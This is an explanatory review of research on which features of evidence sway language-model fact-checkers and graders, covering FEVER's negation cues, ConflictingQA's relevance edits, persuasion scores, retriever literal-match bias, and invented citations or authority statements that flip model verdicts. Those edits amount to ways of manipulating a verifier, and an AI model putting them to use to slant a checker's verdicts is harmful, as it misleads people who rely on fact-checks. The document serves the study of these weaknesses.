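# What makes evidence convincing to language models: relevance, style, source and position cues in automated fact-checking

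## How verifiers read evidence, and the word patterns that misled earlier ones

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge a claim against written evidence. The program that does this, called a verifier, returns a verdict, usually supported, refuted, or not enough evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) traces the development of verifiers from hand-written rules to neural networks such as BERT, and then to large language models. BERT is a small language model by today's standards, and researchers had to train it on many labelled pairs of claim and evidence before it could give verdicts. A model trained this way is called a fine-tuned verifier. A language model verifier is a general-purpose model that gets the claim and the documents in a prompt and needs no such training.

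Documents on the same claim often disagree, so a verifier has to give some more weight than others. Some features that affect this weight have little to do with whether a document is right.

### One claim, from search to verdict

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes the full chain of automated fact-checking. A system first picks out claims worth checking, such as the claim that aspartame, an artificial sweetener, causes cancer, and looks for existing fact-checks of them. Then it gathers evidence, gives a verdict and writes an explanation. One language model can do most of this. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model under test splits a complex claim into smaller ones, finds and summarises evidence, and then writes a justification and a verdict, so it helps choose the evidence it later judges.

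Fact-checking starts with a search for documents. A simple search engine scores each document by the words it shares with the claim and counts rare words more heavily, a method known as TF-IDF. Word overlap is therefore the first cue to affect the evidence, and it is useful at this stage because a page that never mentions aspartame can't help check a claim about it. The wording of the query also affects which documents are found. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran one search for statements that aspartame is safe and another for statements that it is harmful, to collect both sides of the dispute. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, prompted the model Llama 3.1 to write supporting, refuting or neutral texts about a claim to aid the search. They found that about half of the retrieved evidence was unique to each perspective,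 but the final verdicts hardly changed.

Web pages are long, so the system next selects passages from them. Wan and colleagues cut each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept the window that a second model scored as closest to the question. Overlap with the question therefore counts twice before the verifier reads anything. The cut also fixes the excerpt's length and can remove a list of references or a correction at the foot of the page.

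The system then assembles the prompt from the passages, the claim and an instruction. One passage has to come first, so a position effect is possible. The system's builder also chooses whether to print a source label, such as the name of a newspaper, above each passage. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, dates and page headings, so their models received only the text. If four pages copy one press release, the model now receives all four copies together.

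The verdict is the last step. Tone, references and claimed authority (a phrase like "according to the verified source") can sway a language model verifier only at this step, when it reads the prompt. The model also draws on whatever it learned about aspartame in training.

In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey attacks and sort the ways of tampering with evidence along similar lines. An attacker can change what a document says, plant documents in the collection that the system searches, or interfere with the ranking. A web page's author controls its wording completely but can influence its place in the prompt only through the ranking.

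### Reliability and convincingness

Wan and colleagues collected documents that count as a "yes" or a "no" to a question, and the rest of this section depends on that distinction. A Medical News Today article on an observational study counts as a "yes". The study found a 13% higher risk of cancer among people who consumed large quantities of artificial sweeteners. A Reuters article counts as a "no", although it reports that a cancer agency was about to list aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. It also quotes trade associations that attack the agency's review, and it notes that an earlier study could not prove that aspartame was the cause.

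Reliability is how likely a document is to be correct. To estimate it, a reader would want to know how the study accounted for other differences between heavy and light users of sweeteners, and what the trade associations stood to lose. Convincingness is how strongly a document moves the model's answer towards its own position, whether or not that position is correct. Measuring it requires no knowledge of cancer. The document is paired with each opposing document, the model answers the question for each pair, and the document's win rate is the share of answers that agree with it. If the Medical News Today article won nine pairings out of ten, that would show how strongly it sways the model, but it would not be evidence about whether aspartame is harmful.

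A verifier can give more weight to passages that are more likely to be correct, and ideally it would. A label that names a food-safety regulator, for example, may be a good reason to give a passage more weight. A problem arises when the weight changes but the passage's likelihood of being correct does not, as when swapping the order of two articles flips the verdict.

### FEVER and the phrases that gave the answer away

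Fine-tuned verifiers had a related weakness, which involved the claim rather than the evidence. Researchers trained many of these verifiers on *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims released when comparable datasets held a few hundred. Annotators wrote short factual claims based on sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, substituting a similar or dissimilar entity or relation, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label.

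To train a verifier on this material, a researcher joins a claim and its evidence into one input, has the network predict a label, and adjusts the network when its label differs from the annotators'. Because these adjustments depend only on the label, the network can reduce its errors without comparing the two texts if something in the claim predicts the label.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Tal Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone, without the evidence. It still predicted the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the most common label. NSMN, the leading system in the FEVER competition, used the evidence as well but was only about 8 points better.

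To find the cause they looked for phrases that went with one label, and ranked them by a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a phrase and l a label. The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual, and the factor in front of it keeps rare phrases from filling the top of the list. For the label "refuted", most of the phrases on the list, called lexical cues, were negations: "did not", "yet to", "does not", "refused to", "failed to". In the training set, 90% of the occurrences of "yet to" were in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of all claims were refuted. In the development set, which researchers hold back for testing, the figure was 96%.

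This is unsurprising in hindsight, since many people asked to falsify a sentence will negate it. Thorne and colleagues had found in trials that most annotators struggled to think of negations beyond adding "not". They changed the annotation screen to highlight any altered claim that contained the word, but "did not" still came top of the list.

BERT was trained on Wikipedia before it was fine-tuned, so its accuracy on claims alone might have come from facts it learned there. To check, Tal Schuster and colleagues trained another network on the claims alone. Its accuracy was 57.3% with word representations learned from large amounts of text and 54.1% with random ones. Random representations carry no knowledge of the world, so most of the advantage over the 33.3% expected by chance seems to come from patterns in the claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports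 almost the same claim-only accuracy, 61.50%, for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and 88.93% when the model also had the evidence. The evidence therefore improved accuracy, but the score with evidence could not show how much of that accuracy came from lexical cues.

To build the symmetric test set, Tal Schuster and colleagues took existing pairs of claim and evidence and, for each, wrote a second pair by hand that stated a contrary fact but kept the same label. One original claim is that Aristotle spent time in Athens, with evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there. The new claim is that Aristotle did not visit Athens, with evidence that he missed his chance and never saw the city. Each claim's own evidence supports it, and the other claim's evidence refutes it. Across the four combinations, every sentence occurs once with each label, so "did not" no longer helps predict the label. The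 team did this for 239 original pairs, all of which NSMN had already classified correctly, giving 956 pairs in total. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

Accuracy fell steeply on the newly written pairs. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%.

| Fine-tuned verifier | FEVER development set | Newly written pairs |
|---|---|---|
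| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| ESIM, re-weighted training | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT, re-weighted training | 84.6% | 61.6% |

The new pairs contain invented facts about real people, which may have hurt BERT by conflicting with its stored knowledge, independently of vocabulary. But this conflict is probably not the main cause, because ESIM, an older network whose only pretrained part was its word representations, dropped by 25 points, compared with 28 for BERT.

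The last two rows show a remedy. Before training, the team gave extra weight to claims that paired a give-away phrase with an unexpected label, until "did not" went with "refuted" about a third of the time. Accuracy rose by a little over 3 points on the new pairs and fell on ordinary FEVER, as expected if the phrases had contributed to the old score. Later methods did better, but the best result that *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists for the symmetric set is 66.25%, from a model that scored 84.46% on ordinary FEVER.

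### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines this kind of failure in general terms. Its simplest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

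"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. A poor rule fails on the training data. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails on fresh examples of the same kind. A shortcut passes both tests but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the rule the designers intended still works. An ordinary test set therefore cannot expose a shortcut, because it is drawn from the same source as the training data. FEVER fits this description closely. Its development claims came from the same annotation process as its training claims, and "yet to" predicted "refuted" in both. The weakness came to light only when someone built a set in which the phrase did not predict the label.

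A shortcut is a decision rule that works on familiar data but fails when the cue it relies on no longer predicts the correct answer. Showing that a model responds to a cue is not enough to show that it uses a shortcut.

### From the claim to the evidence

A language model can verify claims without being fine-tuned on FEVER, so it has less opportunity to learn that "yet to" means "refuted". *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small open model, judged 75.3% of FEVER claims correctly from the claim alone when it was only prompted, and 82.8% after fine-tuning. With the correct evidence, it scored 89.3% and 90.3%. Fine-tuning added 7.5 points without evidence and 1 point with it, which suggests that part of what the model learned was still the habits of FEVER's annotators.

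The 75.3% is harder to interpret because a model trained on much of the web has stored many of the facts in FEVER, and may have been trained on the dataset itself. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) still includes a claim-only condition, even for prompted language models, but for these models the test cannot separate the effect of lexical cues from that of stored knowledge. With evidence, the prompted Llama verifier lost only a modest amount of accuracy, to 81% to 86%, after crude edits to the wording such as synonyms, swapped words and altered characters.

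Meanwhile, the evidence has become far more varied. A FEVER verifier read a few sentences from Wikipedia, all in much the same tone. A language model verifier that searches the web reads text from newspapers, agencies, companies and anonymous posters, some with references and some without, in whatever order the system supplies it. Such verifiers may now be misled by features of the evidence rather than by words in the claim.

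Researchers testing this took many of their candidate cues from studies of people. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles under different names. Some saw an article on atomic submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others saw it attributed to Pravda. Among the 61 students in the main analysis, net opinion change towards the article's position was 23.0% of cases under trusted sources and 6.6% under distrusted ones. The students learned the facts equally well either way, and four weeks later the gap in opinion had almost closed. Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site’s Credibility?*, had 2,684 people judge live websites and comment on them. Of the comments, 46.1% mentioned the look of the design, 14.3% the accuracy of the information,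 14.1% the site's name or reputation and 9.0% the tone of the writing. Fifteen health and finance experts in a parallel study cared much less about appearance. Fogg and colleagues treat credibility as something an observer perceives, which makes it similar to convincingness. Wan and colleagues drew scientific references and neutral tone from this tradition. Jakob Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, drew on its contrasts between governments, newspapers and private individuals, and measured how each source label shifts a model's answer.

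## Relevance to the question

Wan and colleagues found that a paragraph's resemblance to the question influenced language models more than any other cue they tested. The models tended to agree with paragraphs that closely resembled the question over opposing paragraphs, while added references, neutral tone and technical language did not make paragraphs more convincing. The result comes from ConflictingQA, a dataset the team built from disputed questions and real web pages.

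### ConflictingQA and the win rate

The team prompted GPT-4 to write yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree, in categories from pharmacology to web design, such as whether employers value online degrees less and whether older people need less sleep. For each question, they took the top 20 Google results for each answer. A search for one answer also returns pages that support the other, so GPT-4 and Claude Instant labelled the stance of every page, and the team kept only pages on which the two models agreed. They also discarded irrelevant pages and those whose best passage had too low a similarity score with the question.

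The team also filtered the paragraphs using the model under test. They gave the model each paragraph alongside a placeholder, "This website has no text", and dropped any paragraph whose stance label did not match the model's answer. The dataset therefore differs from model to model. For LLaMA-2 Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, it contains 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs averaging 365 words.

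The win rate is the share of pairings in which the model's answer agrees with a paragraph. For a "yes" paragraph, it is:

WR(y, q) = average over all n in N(q) of 1[ f(y, n, q) = "yes" ]

Here q is the question, y is the paragraph, N(q) is the set of opposing paragraphs and f is the model's answer. The term 1[...] equals 1 when the answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no". The team ran each pair in both orders and kept only paragraphs with at least five different opponents, which left 912 paragraphs for LLaMA-2 Chat.

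In this invented example, one paragraph claims that houseplants clean indoor air and five others, A to E, deny it. Pairing the claim's paragraph with each of the others, in both orders, gives ten answers. The table shows how many answers agree with the claim when its paragraph is unchanged, when it has an added harmless closing sentence, and when it has an added opening sentence that names the question.

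| Opponent (invented data) | Original | Harmless closing sentence | Opening sentence naming the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| C | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| D | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| E | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Win rate | 40% | 50% | 70% |

A count of 1 of 2 means the answer changed with the order. A model that always followed the first paragraph would give every paragraph a win rate of 50%, whatever its content. In the example, the opening sentence raised the win rate by 30 points, but the harmless sentence also raised it by 10, so naming the question accounts for 20 points.

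### Correlations and edits

The team first looked for features of the unedited paragraphs that correlated with a high win rate. They balanced the sample so that each answer had as many convincing paragraphs as unconvincing ones, to keep a general lean towards "yes" or "no" from distorting the comparison. Readability and the number of different words did not correlate with win rate in any of the five models. Positive sentiment and perplexity (how hard a language model finds the text to predict) had small effects that varied between models.

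Similarity to the question mattered more. The team measured it with TAS-B, the search model that had also chosen the passages. TAS-B turns each text into a list of numbers, and multiplying two lists together gives a higher score when the texts are related. This score correlated strongly with win rate for LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM and Claude Instant. The length of the longest run of words shared by the question and paragraph also correlated with win rate, but more weakly.

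GPT-4 did not show the correlation with similarity, but its balanced sample had only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models. In a sample of 38, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. GPT-4 may have relied less on similarity than the other models, or its sample may have been too small to detect the correlation.

Correlation doesn't establish the cause, since a page close to the question may also contain better evidence. The team therefore made counterfactual edits to the paragraphs, most of them with Claude Instant, and compared each edit with a control that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. The last column of the table gives the average length of the longest run of words that the edited paragraph shared with the question.

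| Edit | Type | What it did | Shared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question prefix | Relevance | Opened with a sentence saying that the text is about the question, and quoted it | 6.89 |
| Relevance rewrite | Relevance | Stressed sentences that answer the question and added keywords | 5.08 |
| Single sentence | Relevance | Added one sentence that made the answer obvious | 3.64 |
| Keyword stuffing | Relevance | Added sentences with keywords from the question | 2.47 |
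| More information | Style | Added six sentences on the general topic | 2.46 |
| Contact details | Style | Added the name and phone number of an invented author | 2.41 |
| Scientific references | Style | Added references to scientific sources | 2.38 |
| Confident rewrite | Style | Made every sentence sound certain | 2.17 |
| Objective rewrite | Style | Made the text sound more objective | 2.15 |
| Technical rewrite | Style | Used technical language | 1.97 |

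The relevance edits raised win rates well above the control. Most of the style edits made no difference or lowered them.

The question prefix gives the cleanest result because it adds no information about the answer. Two of the other relevance edits also changed how plainly the paragraph stated its position. For example, the single added sentence could flatly state that making a bottle of water uses more water than the bottle holds. A model may give that paragraph's answer because the conclusion is easier to find, so these two edits do not isolate the effect of overlap with the question.

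Some style edits are also imperfect tests. The prompt for more information was an instruction to add sentences unrelated to the question, so that edit measured the effect of padding rather than further evidence. In one published example, the objective rewrite changed a claim that landlines are "probably more secure" than mobile phones to a claim that they "may offer more secure communication". If such a paragraph then lost more often, the reason could be the weaker claim rather than the calmer tone.

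The team edited only the "yes" paragraphs, so the experiment cannot rule out that repeating the question makes a model more inclined to answer "yes" in general. Editing the "no" paragraphs as well would have settled this. Models do seem to have a similar leaning. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, asked five models about 107 disputed issues without giving them any documents. Every model favoured the "pro" side on most issues, from 57.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

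Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate each text's credibility from one to five. They included examples of a "one" and a "five" in the prompt because the models otherwise gave high ratings too readily. The ratings barely correlated with the win rates. One explanation is that models cannot report what will influence their answers. But the two measures also differ, because the rating prompt asked about credibility, which is closer to reliability than to convincingness, and showed each text alone. A model could rate a page as doubtful and still follow it in a pairing because that page answers the question more directly than the other. In either case, a model's ratings of its documents are a poor predictor of which ones will determine its verdict.

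### How far the result extends

The five models date from 2023, and no study appears to have repeated the ten edits on models from 2025 or 2026. The size of the relevance effect in current models is therefore unknown.

The closest newer test is the MillStone benchmark. Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3, human-written arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, varying the proportion for and against and randomising the order. The models generally moved towards the side with more arguments, but a single dissenting argument could also have a large effect. After reading only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed it in 100% of its answers. Adding one argument in favour cut that to 6.7%. So these newer models still depend heavily on what is in the prompt. But the arguments were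 all on topic and unedited, so the experiment cannot show whether resemblance to the question made some more effective than others.

Triedman and Shmatikov also criticise ConflictingQA because its questions are not neutrally worded, and models tend to agree with a view implied in the prompt. This objection weakens the win rates more than the comparison between edits, since the question is the same before and after an edit. The question prefix edit is an exception because it repeats any slant in the question.

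The yes-or-no format also limits what a model can explain. One ConflictingQA question is whether coral snakes live in Africa. One paragraph reports that Old World coral snakes do, while the opposing paragraph describes where coral snakes live in the southern United States. The first paragraph is both more relevant to the question and better evidence, so a preference for relevant text is sensible in such cases. A model free to write a longer answer could explain that the two paragraphs concern different snakes.

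The models were not shown web addresses, so they had little chance to compare publishers. Schuster and colleagues say the study covers what evidence convinces models, but not whose evidence does. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that background information about media sources helped language models judge claims with conflicting evidence. Relevance was the strongest of the cues in the ConflictingQA prompts, but it might not be the strongest when source labels are present.

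Results from real fact-checking also suggest caution. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims, most of them from fact-checking websites, and paired them with 5,490 pieces of evidence, mostly from automated web searches. They measured features of the evidence, such as word overlap with the claim, length and expressions of uncertainty, and how much each piece influenced the model. No single feature correlated more than weakly with this influence, and properties related to the source mattered more.

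Two differences between the studies could account for this. Hagström and colleagues gave the model one piece of evidence at a time, so it had nothing to compare that evidence with. About half of the automatically retrieved evidence in their dataset also took no clear position or was insufficient to judge the claim, whereas Wan and colleagues had filtered out such material. Relevance may therefore help determine which of two paragraphs a model favors when both give a clear answer, but it may explain little about how a verifier handles the mixed results of an ordinary search.

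### Persuasion scores

Wan and colleagues instructed their models to use only the text in the prompt, but in normal use a document may have to overcome the verifier's stored knowledge. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured the effect of a text on a model that had no such instruction. Their persuasion score compares the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the text:

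ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · log( p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ), summed over all answers a

Here c is the added text and q is a question about a particular person, place or thing. The score is zero if the text leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it rises the more the text changes them. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, and the added text changes these to 90% and 10%. The score is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

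A document that moved the model to 10% "yes" and 90% "no" would have the same score. So the persuasion score measures the size of a change but not its direction, while a win rate counts only answers that agree with the document. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) later proposed a targeted version that measures how far a text moves the model's answers towards a chosen target.

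Du and colleagues took 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages, from the YAGO database. For each kind they used 50 real names and 50 invented ones, and wrote short statements in plain, assertive and negated forms. A plain statement might give the capital of a country, an assertive one would add "definitely", and a negated one would add "not". They tested six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. To limit computation, they looked only at the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

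A statement counted as relevant if it named the thing in the question. Relevant statements had significantly higher scores for 95% to 100% of the fact types when the question was open, and for 83% to 100% when it was a yes-or-no question, depending on the model. The gap tended to be wider for larger models. This is a low bar for relevance, since a model asked for the capital of Slovenia should give more weight to a sentence about Slovenia than to one about Peru. The experiment shows that models largely ignore text about something else, but not whether, as the question prefix suggests, they also favour the closer match of two documents on the same subject.

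Assertive wording raised the scores for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones. Negation often made a significant difference, raising the score for some kinds of fact and lowering it for others. Du and colleagues suspect the models link "definitely" with the answer "Yes" and "not" with the answer "No". If so, part of the effect is similar to that of the lexical cues in FEVER.

Du and colleagues tested whether statements that changed the answer of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters had higher scores than statements that did not. They did for 59% of fact types when the questions were open, but for only 34% when the questions were yes-or-no. A verdict on a claim is closer to a yes-or-no answer, so the score may be a weak guide to which documents a verifier will follow.

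The same model's familiarity with a name also affected how much a text changed its answers. For 73 of the 122 open question types, statements changed answers about real names significantly less than answers about invented ones. A document about an obscure claim may therefore influence a model more than an equally relevant document about a famous one.

### Literal matches in search

Search systems also rank documents higher when they resemble the question. Many now use a dense retriever, a model such as TAS-B that turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by how well their lists match the query's. Unlike a search that counts shared words, it should be able to match texts that say the same thing in different words.

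In practice, dense retrievers still prefer passages that use the same words as the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested this with 250 questions about facts in Wikipedia articles. They changed only the form of a name and compared the retriever's scores. For the question of when Seyhun was born, a passage that gave the Iranian architect's date of birth and called him "Seyhun" scored higher than the same passage with "Houshang Seyhoun".

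They summarised the differences with a t-statistic, the average gap in score divided by its standard error. Values above 1.97 are significant here. When the question used the short form of a name, the t-statistic for preferring a document with the same form reached 14.4 for Contriever trained on search data, a widely used retriever, and 16.6 for another retriever, Dragon+. The preference is therefore very consistent, but the t-statistic doesn't measure how many places a document would gain in a ranking. The problem also occurs outside the constructed pairs, as 11 of 60 retrieval failures that Fayyaz and colleagues examined involved a preference for literal matches.

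A harder test combined several weaknesses. Eight retrievers were given two documents, one that repeated the name in the question without answering it and one that gave the answer among unrelated sentences. For example, when the question was who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document gave the title three times and said that the game received mixed reviews. The second named the publisher, Ubisoft, between sentences about a town in Nigeria. The retrievers preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases.

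Literal matching alone cannot explain that result, because both documents contained the exact title. The document without the answer was also shorter, repeated the title and put it first, and few real pages surround their answer with text about an unrelated place. Still, when given the document with the answer, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o mini 88.0%. When given the document without it, which the retrievers preferred, the models were slightly less accurate than with no document.

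## Length, tone and references in the text

The style edits in ConflictingQA had little effect, but other researchers have found that invented references and emotional wording can greatly change a model's decisions. In most of their experiments, the model graded answers, whereas a verifier has to use documents to reach its own answer.

### Models that grade answers

Researchers often have a language model compare two answers and pick the better one, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2024) tested how easily the verdicts of six such models change. Each model chose between two answers, then chose again after another model had altered one of them without changing whether it was correct. Each model also repeated the original comparison, since a model can give different verdicts on identical input.

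One alteration added an invented citation. In the team's example, a reference to a nonexistent book on decimal comparison supports the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. The team tested citations on 150 pairs from collections of preferred and rejected answers, and tested extra length and emotional wording on 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

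| Model | Invented citation | Repeat, preference pairs | Longer answer | Emotional wording | Repeat, factual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4 | 14.4 | 8.5 | 34.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 30.1 | 0.2 |
| GLM-4 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 22.1 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 34.9 | 0.6 |

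The effect of the citation is the difference between each figure and the one in its repeat column. GPT-4 Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts after the citation was added and 14.4% on an unchanged repeat, so the citation had almost no effect. For ChatGPT, the difference was about 24 percentage points. The 5-point difference for Claude 3.5 could be chance, since there were only 150 pairs. Invented books and quotations generally had more effect than invented web addresses. Ye and colleagues also cite *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study in which fabricated citations disrupted model graders' judgments.

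These percentages count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether emotional wording helped or hurt an answer. It mostly hurt. The models' accuracy usually fell when the emotional wording was in the better answer and tended to rise when it was in the worse one. Fearful wording had the largest effect and cheerful wording the smallest. The edits were also extreme. In one, the speaker regrets that a piece of arithmetic "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". The objective rewrite in ConflictingQA may have had so little effect because it started from ordinary web pages, which had much less emotion to remove.

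Ye and colleagues conclude that such biases are stronger on preference data than on factual data, perhaps because two answers to a factual question differ more clearly in quality. But they tested citations only on preference data, and length and emotion only on factual data, so the difference could come from the cues, the data or both.

### Authority statements on wrong answers

A later experiment used the same cue on both kinds of data and got the opposite result. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) attached statements of authority to wrong answers. In one example, a Harvard chemist endorses nitrogen as the element with the symbol Na. The factual questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The preference questions offered two answers, and the one marked as preferred in the dataset counted as correct.

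The team tested three ordinary models and two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives the average accuracy of all five.

| Dataset | Type | Without statement | With statement | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | Preference | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| Orca-DPO | Preference | 71% | 73% | +2 |
| Py-DPO | Preference | 75% | 74% | −1 |
| Truthy-DPO | Preference | 65% | 64% | −1 |
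| Mathematics | Factual | 61% | 47% | −14 |
| Chemistry | Factual | 55% | 39% | −16 |
| History | Factual | 68% | 51% | −17 |
| Psychology | Factual | 77% | 66% | −11 |

Oddly, praising a wrong answer raised accuracy from 66% to 74%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the praise makes a model check the answers more carefully, but noise is a simpler explanation. Across the paper's four experiments on Emerton-DPO, average accuracy before any manipulation ranged from 66% to 75%, a range that includes the whole rise.

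The losses on factual questions are harder to dismiss, because accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and subject. The team thinks models defer to authority when they lack confidence, and describes a chemistry question on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Reasoning reduced the losses in only some subjects. In mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 lost 3 points while its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, lost 27, but in psychology both lost 12. In history, a smaller reasoning model built from Llama 3.3 lost 32 points, compared with 17 for Llama 3.3 itself.

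The exam format probably contributed as well. An exam option may be a single word or number, so an expert's endorsement can be the only text in the prompt that argues for it. Because the endorsement names an answer, it is closer to additional evidence than to a matter of style. The references in ConflictingQA were attached to paragraphs that already argued for a position, and they gave the model no new reason to choose that position.

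### Why a grade is not a verdict

A model comparing two answers may reasonably give credit for references, completeness and readability, since these help make an answer good. A verifier, however, has to decide whether a claim is true, and a well-presented page can be wrong about that. Such cues could therefore raise a document's grade without changing any verdict.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave both tasks to the same two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. They had each model rewrite human-written passages that answered real search questions, and produced versions with a false answer in place of the true one. Asked to rate passage quality from one to five, both models scored their own false passages higher than the true human ones. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, GPT-3.5 gave its false passages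 an average of 4.09 and the true human ones 4.00, while Llama 2 gave 3.87 and 3.70.

The result was different when the models had to answer the question with both passages provided. GPT-3.5 gave the true answer from the human passage 70.3% of the time, and Llama 2 did so 81.4% of the time. Stored knowledge explains only part of this. On questions that a model had failed in all five attempts without a passage, it still chose a true passage over a false one in 57% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

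The wording of the rating task also affected the results. When Chen and colleagues asked how suitable a passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 rated the true human passages above its own false ones, 3.27 to 3.00. Llama 2 still preferred its own on Natural Questions, by a wider margin than before. Since even a single model can give different results on the two tasks, results from graders are weak evidence about verifiers. The exam questions are a partial exception, because a model picking the right option from ten is deciding what is true.

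### Length

Length is hard to separate from style because a longer text contains more of almost everything. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, give a clear example, although they studied which sentences seem important, not which evidence is believed. They compared the sentences that 18 models ranked most important in 120 web documents with those readers had highlighted for their own purposes. At first the models seemed to prefer a style with more definitions, capitalised words and sentences of several clauses.

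But the sentences that only models chose were also 20.5 characters longer on average than those that only readers chose, and they appeared earlier in the document. A longer sentence is more likely to contain a capital letter or a second clause. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared sentences of similar length and position, only two of the eleven surface features still differed at the 5% level, and neither difference remained significant after a correction for testing eleven features.

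The same problem affects studies of formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 contests on Compar:IA, a French website where people vote between two chatbot answers. Formatting was associated with an advantage of 20.4% on its own, and 11.0% after controlling for length and features of the language. The voters were people, not models, and the association may not be causal, but a study of language models could also overstate the effect of headings and bold type if it ignored length.

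*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that telling four models to ignore length when grading answers to scientific questions left 97% to 99% of their verdicts unchanged. Length may have had little influence on those models to begin with, or the instruction may have failed to remove that influence. Only a test that changes the length itself could show which explanation is right.

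To test the effect of length alone, an experimenter would lengthen a document with sentences that add no support for its answer, use no words from the question and keep the same tone. The sentence with the answer would have to stay equally easy to find, because padding placed before it pushes it deeper into the text. The experimenter would then compare the win rates of the two versions, for documents on each side of the question.

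The ConflictingQA edit that added six sentences on the general topic came fairly close to testing length, and it did not make the paragraph more convincing. Chen and colleagues compared passages of more than 300 words with ones of ordinary length, about 100 words in Natural Questions and 70 in MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries. The models chose the long passage in 40% to 55.5% of cases, showing no consistent preference for either length. The sample was 100 passages, so the study could have missed a modest preference. Both passages also contained the correct answer, so the team had to ask the model which one it had used, and models may report this incorrectly.

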